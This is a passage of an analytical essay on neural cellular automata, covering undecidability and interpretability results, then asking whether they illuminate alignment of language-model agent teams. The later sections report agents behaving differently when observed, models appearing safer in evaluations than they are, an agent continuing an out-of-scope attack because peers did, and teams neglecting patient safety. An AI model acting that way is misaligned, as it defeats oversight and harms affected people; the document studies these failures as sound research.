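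Someone who claims to understand a rule could mean that they can describe what a cell does for each input, explain a behavior they have already seen (such as how a lizard regrows a leg), or predict what the cells will do in conditions that no one has tried.

Description is the easiest test, since the program is a complete description, but the individual weights mean little. The lizard's 12 hidden channels all start with the same value in the seed, so a designer could put them in any of 479,001,600 orders, rearrange the weights to match, and get exactly the same lizard. Prediction is the hardest test, because an explanation can fit everything seen so far and still fail in new conditions.

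### Questions that no program can answer for every rule

Some questions about ordinary cellular automata are undecidable, which means no program can answer them correctly for every rule. For example, Jarkko Kari proved in 1992 that it is undecidable whether a rule is nilpotent, meaning that every starting pattern ends in the same uniform grid.

In 1994, Kari proved a much broader result about limit sets. A rule's limit set contains every pattern that can still appear after any number of steps, however large:

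Ω = X ∩ F(X) ∩ F(F(X)) ∩ …

Here X is the set of all patterns on the grid, F is one step of the rule, and ∩ keeps only the patterns common to all the sets. For example, suppose that in an endless row, a cell becomes 0 if it or either neighbor is 0, and stays 1 otherwise. A block of five 1s can appear after 1,000 steps if the row began with a block of 2,005. But every gap of 0s between two blocks grows by two cells per step, so a gap of three can't appear after two or more steps. Every finite gap is eventually ruled out in this way, so the limit set contains only patterns with at most one block of 1s.

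That rule is easy to analyze, but Kari's theorem shows that no method works for every rule. Every property of limit sets is undecidable unless all limit sets have it or none does. It is known as a Rice-type theorem, after Rice's 1953 result about computer programs.

Guillon and Richard (2010), in *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata*, build on Kari's proof. They combine in one automaton a rule N that may or may not be nilpotent, a hidden pattern, and a timer that can release the pattern arbitrarily late. If N is nilpotent, it always destroys the hidden pattern within a limited time. If it isn't, the pattern can survive until the timer releases it, however late, so the pattern belongs to the limit set. A program that could test the limit set for the chosen property could therefore determine whether N is nilpotent, which no program can do for every N.

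The theorem requires an infinite grid, a finite number of states per cell and cells that all update together. Guillon and Richard extended it to one-dimensional automata whose cells have only two states, except that a program can check whether every pattern has a predecessor. *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) proves the same kind of result for the patterns that typical starting patterns approach, so looking only at typical starts doesn't help either. But the theorem covers only which patterns survive, not how they change from one step to the next. *Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata* (2009) notes that some nontrivial properties of these changes are decidable, but proves that a large class of them is not.

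### When is there a shortcut?

*The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) separates questions about an unlimited future from the more modest question of what state one cell will hold after a fixed number of steps. Running the rule for that many steps always answers the more modest question, so the issue is how much computation this takes.

A cell's state after t steps depends on a region that widens with every step back in time. On a two-dimensional grid with 3 × 3 neighborhoods, computing the state of one cell takes 1,330 cell updates for 10 steps and 10,660 for 20. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* states that simulation generally takes time proportional to t^(d+1) on a grid with d dimensions, or to t with enough parallel processors.

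Some rules allow a much faster answer. Suppose each cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. It follows algebraically that after 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away was 1 at the start. This replaces about a million updates with one comparison. *Predicting Non-linear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones* finds similar shortcuts for some less regular rules, but its methods did not work on several others, including Rule 110.

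Rule 110 has just eight instructions, one for each possible state of a cell and its two neighbors. According to *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009), Neary and Woods proved that predicting it is P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Most computer scientists doubt that parallel processors could enormously speed up any P-complete problem, because they could then do the same for every problem solvable in polynomial time.

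*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that even eight simple rules can prevent any shortcut to predicting the collective. The proof supports this only if an enormous parallel speedup is impossible, which no one has shown. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* states this condition explicitly. It shows how to build logic circuits into the starting patterns of two neighbor-voting rules, so that predicting how a pattern develops means working out what its circuit computes. These results also concern the hardest starting patterns, and a typical one may be easier to predict.

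### What changes on a finite grid?

The undecidability results don't apply directly to an NCA on a computer, because its grid is finite and its numbers have limited precision. At 32 bits each, the 25,600 numbers in a lizard grid allow 2^819,200 possible states. If every cell updates at every step, the grid must eventually repeat a state, so a program could in principle run the NCA from every starting state until a state repeats. In practice, no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of the starting states.

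Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot (2025), in *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds*, describe a finite counterpart of the Rice-type theorem. For networks of cells whose update rules are given as a logic circuit, every property that a certain formal language can express is either trivial or hard to check, meaning that all known methods can take exponentially long. For example, deciding whether the network has a state that stays unchanged is NP-complete, and deciding whether the network is nilpotent is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder.

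Their proof starts from a logical formula. A formula with 20 true-or-false variables has 1,048,576 possible assignments, and finding out whether any assignment makes the formula true is a famously hard problem. The proof turns the formula into a network that has the chosen property only if such an assignment exists (or, for some properties, only if none exists). A fast way to check the property would therefore also be a fast way to find out whether the formula can be true.

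However, each cell in these networks may have its own rule and read any other cell, so the proof doesn't show that the same questions are equally hard when all cells share one local rule. Knowing in advance that a network meets some condition can also matter. *Complexity lower bounds for succinct binary structures of bounded clique-width with restrictions* (2026) studies such networks, and one of its theorems guarantees only that checking a property is at least as hard as predicting Rule 110.

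These theorems rule out fast methods that work on every network, but a particular lizard rule might still be easy to predict. Trained rules are also far from typical, because training selects those that reach a target. Someone who knows that a lizard rule was trained on damage can predict, without inspecting the rule's weights, that the lizard will probably regrow a leg. But that prediction comes from the training history, and it becomes less reliable as conditions differ more from those in training.

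### Texture cells as local algorithms

In *Self-Organising Textures*, Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what trained cells compute. They trained NCAs to imitate the general look of a texture, such as bubbles or woven threads, rather than reproduce an exact picture. The finished textures kept moving, which made it possible to watch how the cells built them.

In a black-and-white checkered texture, patches first became all black or all white, then adjusted their size. In a striped texture, misplaced fragments traveled along a stripe until they joined another fragment or disappeared. Bubbles drifted at different speeds without touching, and if two came too close, one collapsed. Niklasson and colleagues argue that the cells had learned "distributed, local, algorithms", much like those a programmer might write.

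For the checkered texture, they sketch such an algorithm. Each cell could adopt the most common color around it, then use hidden channels to measure its distance from the edges of its patch, with a value that falls by a fixed amount from cell to cell. When they displayed the main patterns in the hidden channels as colors, each square did have a smooth gradient across its diagonal, with different values in black and white squares. They think the cells likely use this gradient as a local coordinate system.

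The gradient fits the proposed algorithm, but it could also be a by-product of some other process. A direct test would stretch the gradient in one square and check whether the square changes size by the predicted amount. Niklasson and colleagues suggest that changing hidden states might alter a pattern's shape, but for these textures they only observed the channels. They call the analysis of hidden states "something of a dark art". The later matrix experiments changed the lizard's form by altering its cells' states, but the researchers found those changes through training rather than by inspecting the rule.

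Their account therefore explains behavior they had already seen, and they based it on watching the running texture, not on the weights.

### Reading the rule as a differential equation

Niklasson and colleagues also interpret an NCA as an approximation of a differential equation, the kind that physicists use to describe how heat spreads or chemicals react:

∂s/∂t = f(s, ∇s, ∇²s)

The left side is how fast the state s at a point changes over time. The gradient ∇s describes how s changes across space, and the Laplacian ∇²s compares the point with its surroundings. The trained network supplies the function f. To run the equation on a computer, a programmer replaces continuous space with a grid and continuous time with small steps:

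s(t + Δt) = s(t) + Δt · f(s, ∇s, ∇²s)

Sobel filters estimate the gradient. The texture model also estimates the Laplacian, using a third filter that gives weight 1 to the diagonal neighbors, 2 to the other four and −12 to the cell itself. This is one step of an NCA, apart from randomly skipped updates.

This interpretation implies that the same f should work on any surface where the two estimates can be defined. Niklasson and colleagues rewrote the filters for hexagonal cells, which have six neighbors instead of eight. After briefly realigning, cells trained only on a square grid produced the same textures on the hexagonal one. The model also worked when they rotated the filters, even by different angles in different cells.

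The form of the rule implies the hexagonal result, though the article doesn't report that anyone predicted it before seeing it. The implication doesn't depend on the trained weights, so it applies equally to bubbles, stripes or a failed texture, and we can't predict from it which of them the cells will make. The speed limit of one cell per step also doesn't depend on the weights.

*NoiseNCA* (2024) reports that trained NCAs tended to depend on the time step used in training. This fits poorly with the differential-equation reading, which treats an NCA as an approximation of a continuous process and so implies that smaller steps should give nearly the same pattern. A rule can have the form of a differential equation and still rely on the grid and time step it was trained on.

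Knowing the exact equation isn't enough to predict the pattern either. The Gray–Scott model of two reacting chemicals has two adjustable numbers, but small changes to them produce so many different patterns that there is an interactive atlas for exploring them.

### Measuring how information moves

Masumori and colleagues let eight damage-trained lizards settle and then recorded how much every channel in every cell varied over time. Quiet cells varied by about 0.0001 and the most active by about 0.01. The active cells formed a few small clusters, mostly near edges and protrusions such as the legs, and the clusters appeared in nearly the same places in every channel. The researchers call these clusters fluctuation cores. The variation persisted when every cell updated at every step, so random skipping of updates isn't its only cause.

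To see where information travels, they measured transfer entropy, which is how much a neighbor's present state helps to predict a cell's next state when the cell's own present state is already known:

TE(X→Y) = average of log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

Here y and y′ are the cell's present and next values, x is the neighbor's present value, and p(y′ | y) is the probability of y′ given y. If a fair coin flip sets the neighbor's value at every step and the cell copies that value, knowing x raises the probability of predicting y′ correctly from ½ to 1, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. If the cell's next value doesn't depend on the neighbor's value, the transfer entropy is 0.

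Masumori and colleagues sorted each channel's values into eight levels and subtracted incoming from outgoing transfer entropy for each pair of neighbors, which gave an arrow at every cell. In an undamaged lizard, the arrows mostly pointed away from the fluctuation cores. In the first 20 steps after damage, arrows just outside the wound pointed toward it, while those farther away pointed outward. The researchers interpret this as local repair combined with a signal to the rest of the body.

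They also asked how a cell's own state and its readings from the horizontal and vertical filters jointly predict the change in the cell. Information about the change is redundant if each of these three inputs provides it alone, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it is available only from a combination. For instance, if a cell changes only when exactly one of two random on-off inputs is on, neither input alone helps predict the change, but together they determine it. In resting lizards, synergy was the largest part. During recovery, redundancy rose while synergy and unique information fell. Lizards, butterflies, fish and dinosaurs all showed a similar shift toward redundancy.

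Masumori and colleagues warn that transfer entropy measures prediction, not cause. Neighboring cells perceive overlapping areas, so one can help predict another because both respond to a third. Synergy can also look larger than it is, because three inputs and one output with eight levels each have 4,096 possible combinations, and a short recording contains few examples of most of them. The researchers repeated the arrow analysis with 4 and 16 levels and got the same pattern, but they report no such check for synergy.

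All these numbers were measured while the lizard automata were running. They might support predictions, such as that blocking signals just outside a wound does more harm than blocking the same number elsewhere. Masumori and colleagues blocked small updates far from a wound, which impaired repair, but they didn't use the arrows to predict which cells would matter most.

### Rules made of logic gates

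If a neural network is hard to read, a designer can train something simpler in its place. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti and colleagues built the rule from logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one, using one of 16 possible operations, such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The wiring between the gates stays fixed, and training chooses the operation for each gate.

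To make gradients usable, the bits can take any value from 0 to 1 during training, and formulas replace the operations:

a AND b = a · b

a OR b = a + b − a · b

Each gate outputs a weighted average of all 16 operations, and training adjusts the weights. For example, if a gate weights AND at 70% and OR at 30%, and its inputs are 0.9 and 0.2, AND gives 0.18 and OR gives 0.92, so the output is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.402. After training, each gate keeps only its most heavily weighted operation, here AND, and the rule becomes an ordinary digital circuit.

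| Task | Bits per cell | Active gates |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 1 | 336 |
| Checkerboard | 8 | 22 |
| Diagonal colored stripes | 64 | 465 |
| Outline of a lizard | 128 | 577 |

The gate counts leave out gates that only pass a bit along. For the checkerboard, removing gates with no connection to the output left five. Miotti and colleagues suggest that the size of the circuit matches the complexity of the pattern. The evidence is weak, because the number of bits per cell also varies widely between experiments, and the Game of Life needed 336 gates for a rule that can be stated in one sentence. A circuit of several hundred gates also isn't easy to read.

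The checkerboard circuit has five gates, few enough for a person to follow completely, but Miotti and colleagues found out what it does by running it. The pattern spread from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favored that direction, which they call an intriguing emergent property. In further runs, the circuit also worked on a larger grid, with disabled cells and with random updates. They don't report using the gates to predict any of these results.

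The wiring could support such predictions. If the five gates turned out to read only cells below and to the left, a broken cell could never affect anything below it or to its left, on a grid of any size. A researcher could write down this prediction and others, such as what happens on a grid whose width doesn't fit a whole number of squares, before running the circuit.

### The strongest case

Miotti and colleagues' Game of Life circuit comes closest to a successful prediction. The circuit gave the correct output for all 512 arrangements of a cell and its neighbors, so it must behave exactly like Life on a grid of any size, as long as all the cells update together. On a larger grid, it produced the expected crawling gliders and stable blocks.

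Inspecting one cell here predicts the whole grid with certainty, but the prediction relies on what people already knew from running Life since 1970. The 512 checks show that the circuit will produce whatever Life produces, but they don't show that Life produces gliders. The method also becomes impractical when cells hold more bits. With 8 bits per cell, a 3 × 3 block has 2^72 arrangements, or almost five billion trillion. A circuit as small as the pruned checkerboard's would need far fewer checks, because its gates don't use most of those bits.

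No one in these studies predicted an unfamiliar behavior of the whole grid by reading a trained rule and then confirmed the prediction by running the cells.

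## Do neural cellular automata tell us anything about aligning groups of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Developers now combine agents into teams. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend, and developers mostly train and test for it one model at a time, which doesn't show how a team of aligned models will behave. NCA researchers face a similar problem in predicting how a grid will behave from the rule each cell follows. If the two problems are similar enough, researchers could study group failures on a grid, where they can record and change every signal, and apply what they learn to teams of agents.

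### What supporters of the testbed claim

Hartl and colleagues make the most direct claim in their 2025 review, where they write that AI systems modeled on living cells "may be beneficial for the problem of alignment". They think designers could make such systems adaptable, resilient and collaborative. They also expect the methods of neuroscience and psychology to work on these systems, because they would share the layered organization of living things, in which cells, tissues and organs each pursue their own goals.

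This claim is about AI systems that someone might build from NCAs, not today's teams of language-model agents, and the review doesn't test it. A resilient system also isn't necessarily aligned, since it may undo a deliberate correction, as the lizard did once researchers stopped applying their matrix.

The review acknowledges that NCAs are toy models, though a designer can adjust their complexity, and that they treat cells as largely identical. Two NCAs trained separately may reach the same result through quite different signals, so they work together poorly.

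Other supporters start from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent perceives and acts to reduce free energy, a measure of the mismatch between what it predicts and what it observes. According to *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021), a group that persists approximately minimizes free energy as a whole, while its members approximately minimize their own. The same mathematics could then describe a cell, a lizard pattern, an agent and a team. But a system can have low free energy, meaning that it predicts its surroundings well, and still have goals that people don't want.

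Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) go further in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*. They propose that all cognition consists of building an internal map of a problem and moving through it to reduce error. Their examples include flatworms, NCAs and transformers, the networks behind most language models. If they are right, these systems share a general way of working. But we can't infer which failures they share from such a broad description, because it fits systems that fail as well as those that don't.

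The blog post *Neural Cellular Automata, Active Inference, and the Mystery of Biological Computation* describes an NCA trained to predict a video with 99% of its pixels removed at random. The post reports that the NCA reconstructed the video well and also worked on new ones. However, the cells only predict, while active inference also involves acting on the world. It is also unclear how much the cells learned, because the post leaves a comparison with simply repeating the last pixel received for future work.

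Continuous cellular automata may also be useful for studying what makes something an agent. In Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, researchers have used gradients to find moving patterns that survive disturbances. A researcher could try to define a measure that picks out such patterns automatically, then train new automata to score highly on it. If the results didn't look like agents, the measure would be missing something. Studying what an agent is, however, is a separate project from predicting how a team of agents behaves.

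### How closely do cells resemble agents?

| Feature | Standard NCA | Typical team of language-model agents | Closest NCA experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | One network for all cells | Often one model with different instructions | Petri Dish NCA, with up to 15 rules |
| Goal | One loss for the whole grid | A shared task divided into parts | Petri Dish NCA, where each rule gains from its own territory |
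| Learning during use | None, but cell states change | Usually none, but each agent's text record grows | Petri Dish NCA, where all rules keep learning |
| Communication | Numbers that neighbors read | Messages and files in ordinary language | Singh's mismatched message codes |
| Knowledge of an overseer | None | Possible | None |

Like NCA cells, AI agents in a team can share one rule. In the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), all the agents in a team ran on the same model but differed in their instructions and in what they had read, much as NCA cells differ in their states. Both kinds of group also stop learning after training unless the designer arranges otherwise.

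Neural cellular automata and language models differ much more in how they are trained. NCA training adjusts the rule based on its effect on the whole grid. Developers usually train a language model on its own, and someone else later has several copies work together. Stovold's geckos grew alone in training and sometimes broke down side by side, so they may be a closer match to groups of language models than the competing rules of Petri Dish NCA are.

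*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) states that "alignment does not generally compose", meaning that AI systems that behave well alone can fail to behave well as a group. The geckos show that this can happen even when goals don't conflict, since both run the same rule and have the same target.

An AI agent can message just one other agent, ask a question, leave a file for later or lie, whereas an NCA cell shows the same numbers to all its neighbors. Models from different developers can also read each other's English, while separately trained NCAs generally can't use each other's channels.

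The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. Großmann cites research in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being observed. In another study he cites, models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, which suggests that a model can look safer in such tests than it is. An NCA cell has no information about who is testing it or why. Even adversarial cells don't work out how to exploit the host rule, because the training program does that.

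A designer could give cells an extra channel that shows whether a run counts toward the loss. Training might then produce a rule that builds the lizard only in runs that count. The result would resemble that of deceiving an overseer, but the cells would be responding to a label they were given, whereas an agent might infer from subtle clues that it is being tested.

### Safe alone, less safe in a team

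Srinivasan and colleagues measured how well safe behavior carries over from one agent to a team. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than an average of $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases therefore costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals.

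The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In a second task, the agents had to recommend 50 news articles while limiting misinformation and attracting many views. The table shows how far the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's, based on about 30 runs of each setup.

| Claude model | Sepsis: share of cases caught | News: share of articles that aren't misinformation |
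|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview's gap on the sepsis task means the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. But the same model had the smallest gap on the news task, so neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicts how safe its teams will be on another task.

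The researchers call the news task's two goals incompatible, but they don't mention that neither seems reachable even alone. Half of the 90 test articles are misinformation, so any list of 50 contains at least five misinformation articles, or 10%, and the limit was 5%. The 50 most-viewed articles also fall short of the required five million views. The comparison between one agent and a team is still fair, because both faced the same targets.

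Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Another language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams, even though a team had nine agents who could have done them. Across all models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs in which agents had done these three things to the same extent.

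That calculation doesn't prove the cause, because runs with more testing may also have been more careful in other ways. The model that read the transcripts was also given each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each judgment with a quotation. On the news task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

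Experiments with the team's structure provide better evidence. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

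The researchers found a similar pattern when agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests, such as help evading sanctions. Teams running Opus 4.1 clearly scored lower on ethics than a single agent, and adding an independent ethics lead reversed this. The gaps were smaller for most other models. The study tested only Anthropic models, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

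The successful remedy gives one member a view of the whole system and the authority to change any part of it. No cell in a standard NCA can have either. Someone who used NCAs as a guide to building agent teams would probably look for better local rules and could easily miss this solution.

### When agents follow the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler kind of group that is closer to a cellular automaton. Each of 50 agents supports one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees the opinions of all the others and picks which of the two to support. The agents have no memory, exchange no arguments and all run the same model. The researchers tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control to cats versus dogs.

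They describe the state of the group with a number m, which is +1 if all agents support opinion A, −1 if all support B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. The probability that an agent chooses A closely followed the same formula for almost all models and opinions:

P(m) = ½ · [1 + tanh(β · (m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is the model's own leaning, positive if it prefers A. If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports B, m is −0.9 and the agent chooses A only 4% of the time. A group that starts out mostly supporting B can therefore stay that way, even though every member leans toward A.

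Whether this can happen depends on both numbers. If β is 1 or less, the group always returns to its own leaning. If β is greater than 1, it can get stuck on the other opinion as long as h, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · arctanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where arctanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27, so the group in the example can get stuck. De Marzo and colleagues plotted every combination of model and opinion pair on a chart of β against h, with this limit as the boundary. Physicists call such a chart a phase diagram and use the same equations for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another.

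More than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the region where Gemma 3 27B can get stuck, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the ChatGPT model. To check the region's boundary, the researchers took 20 pairs for each of the nine models and started ten groups per pair with 95% of agents holding the opinion that the model did not favor. The boundary largely separated the groups that stayed with that opinion from those that returned to the favored one.

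This is a successful prediction of a group's behavior from its members' behavior, which no one has yet achieved by reading a trained NCA rule. It worked because each agent's response depends on a single number, the balance of opinion, whereas an NCA cell responds to dozens of changing numbers.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite of the opinion it reaches from an even split. For most of their opinion pairs, this is weak evidence about safety, because people also disagree on topics like gun control. The prompt also encourages conformity, because it shows each agent only the others' opinions. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the commercial ones were small versions with little or no time to reason. The researchers report that more capable models follow the majority more closely, but it's unclear whether this holds for agents that can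 examine evidence and argue.

### Reliability through separate roles

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) assumes that individual agents are unreliable and tries to make the group reliable anyway, as companies do with auditors. He built a writing system with seven roles. One agent writes a draft, and another checks it against the sources. A third judges the argument without access to the sources, so it can't use them to fill gaps in the text. The software enforces this restriction, so the agent can't ignore it.

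Waites describes 474 writing tasks, of which 69% were completed. The checker rejected 52% of 733 documents for containing at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with full scores, the average score rose by 25 points out of 100 between the first and last draft.

These numbers don't show that the structure made the group reliable. No one independently checked the verdicts, so the 52% could include many mistakes. A checker that flipped a coin would also produce the near-even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites cites as evidence of real quality control. The scores rise partly because the system keeps revising a draft until its score reaches 85. Waites says that his observations are not controlled experiments and calls for a comparison with a single agent.

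In Waites's most interesting case, the agents had to summarize a body of research using only a list of search results, which they couldn't do honestly. In the first draft, they invented themes. In the second, they admitted the problem and asked for clarification. In the third, which scored 28, they just listed the papers. In the fourth, which scored 85, they refused the task and suggested alternatives. Waites concludes that the structure made honesty the best strategy. But the checker also rejected the second draft, which was already honest, and the agents had access to his theory about how such structures should work.

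Srinivasan and colleagues tested safety reviews that often failed to help, which is reason for further doubt. The two tasks differ, though, because a reviewer can check a factual claim against a source but can't look up how many missed sepsis cases are worth a given saving.

The read-only channels in NCAs, such as the pixel brightness in the digit classifier, are a simple form of enforced restriction. No one seems to have compared how NCAs with and without these channels respond to attack. Such a comparison would take few resources and could help study one part of Waites's idea, although NCAs have nothing like his separate writers and judges.

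### Can a few corrupted agents turn a consensus?

In the digit classifier, adversarial cells often changed the label of the whole digit even when they were only 1% of the total. If this carries over to AI agents, a few corrupted agents should be able to change what a large team agrees on. The effect should be strongest in teams whose members readily revise their answers when others disagree.

De Marzo and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They added stubborn agents that never change their opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. For one pair of opinions about gender, 35 stubborn agents changed the majority, and removing them did not reverse the change. For renewable against non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The researchers report that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases.

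Their equations also give the tipping point, which for β = 2 and h = 0.1 is about 0.28 stubborn agents per regular agent, or 14 for a group of 50 regular agents. A group that follows the majority more weakly, or leans more strongly toward its original opinion, would be harder to tip for good.

These results support the general prediction that a minority can turn a group, but only under some conditions. They don't support the 1% figure. The stubborn agents only repeat an opinion. An attacker who optimized the agents' messages, as training does for adversarial cells, might need fewer agents, but the study didn't test this.

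Recovery after the attack may be a better point of comparison. Once the researchers removed the adversarial cells, most digits regained the correct label, as the group of agents recovered on renewable energy. The digits probably recovered because their pixels stay the same throughout and keep pulling the cells toward the correct label, much as a strong leaning pulls the agents back. If so, agents that can keep checking an unchanging source of evidence should recover better than agents that see only one another's opinions. This remains untested, because De Marzo and colleagues gave their agents no such evidence.

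Agents can also mention their peers as a reason to continue. Großmann quotes an agent involved in the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which the research organization METR investigated. The agent recognized that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued with the words "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". But the quotation doesn't show that the agent would have stopped if it had been alone.

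### Does practice with varied messages protect a team?

Singh's NCA stayed accurate when groups of cells used different message codes, provided it had been trained on such differences. If this carries over to AI agents, training a team with partners that communicate in different ways should make it more robust to partners with unfamiliar habits.

Suppose one programmer writes "done" when the code exists, and another writes it only when the code has passed its tests. A team that had trained with both meanings might learn to ask which one applies, while a team that had trained with only one might release untested code.

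None of the three studies of language-model groups tests this. In two of them, all the agents in a group ran on the same model, and in the third, Waites used models from a single family. The NCA evidence is also weak, because Singh never tested the mixed-code model on an unfamiliar shuffle. A convincing experiment would test agents on message conventions absent from their training and compare them with agents trained for just as long on a single convention.

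The prediction could fail because language models, unlike the cells in the grid, were already trained on text in a huge variety of styles, so a little more variety may add nothing. They can also reply with clarifying questions, while Singh's cells can only use the numbers they receive.

### When similar results have different causes

The main objection to using NCAs as a testbed is that two groups can fail in the same way for different reasons. A wound in a lizard pattern might stay open because the cells that could repair it receive no signal. In the sepsis task, a team also left a fault unrepaired, but its programmers could have run the whole program, and some saw harm and did nothing.

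The difference affects which remedy to try first. Better communication should help the cells, so a researcher who relied on them would have started with that. In the sepsis task, however, a group chat raised the safety score by about 12 points, which was not statistically significant, while the agent responsible for safety raised it by 26.

Singh gives the best reply to this objection. He suggests that differences between message codes may be enough to produce two effects reported in human groups: mixed groups take longer to coordinate, and experience with diversity makes them more robust. His cells have no culture, prejudice or distrust, so if they show the same effects, none of these is necessary. Researchers can use a simple model to identify a sufficient cause in this way because they know everything that went into it.

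Something that can cause an effect may not be what caused it in a particular case. A mixed team of agents could be slow because its members misread one another, or because they check each other's work more carefully. To find out, a researcher would have to change only the suspected cause in a real team and see whether the delay changes. The researcher would use the NCA only to choose which cause to test.

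Singh, like De Marzo and colleagues, compares agreement to the behavior of magnets, but the shared mathematics doesn't remove this problem. Singh treats a block of cells with a foreign code as a defect in a magnet, with disagreement trapped at its edge. His cells read only their neighbors, while the agents read the whole group. In the physicists' model, a long chain of magnets that affect only their neighbors can't keep a lasting majority at any temperature above absolute zero, whereas magnets that all affect one another can. A threshold measured on Singh's ring would therefore be of little help in predicting the behavior of a team in which everyone reads everything.

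No study seems to have tested whether a result from an NCA carries over to a group of AI agents. Such a test would have to state the prediction before running the agents and show that it is more accurate than a guess based on human groups or magnets. Researchers who study agent groups have so far taken their ideas from other fields. Srinivasan and colleagues drew on research into bystanders in emergencies, De Marzo and colleagues on physics, and Waites on organization theory.
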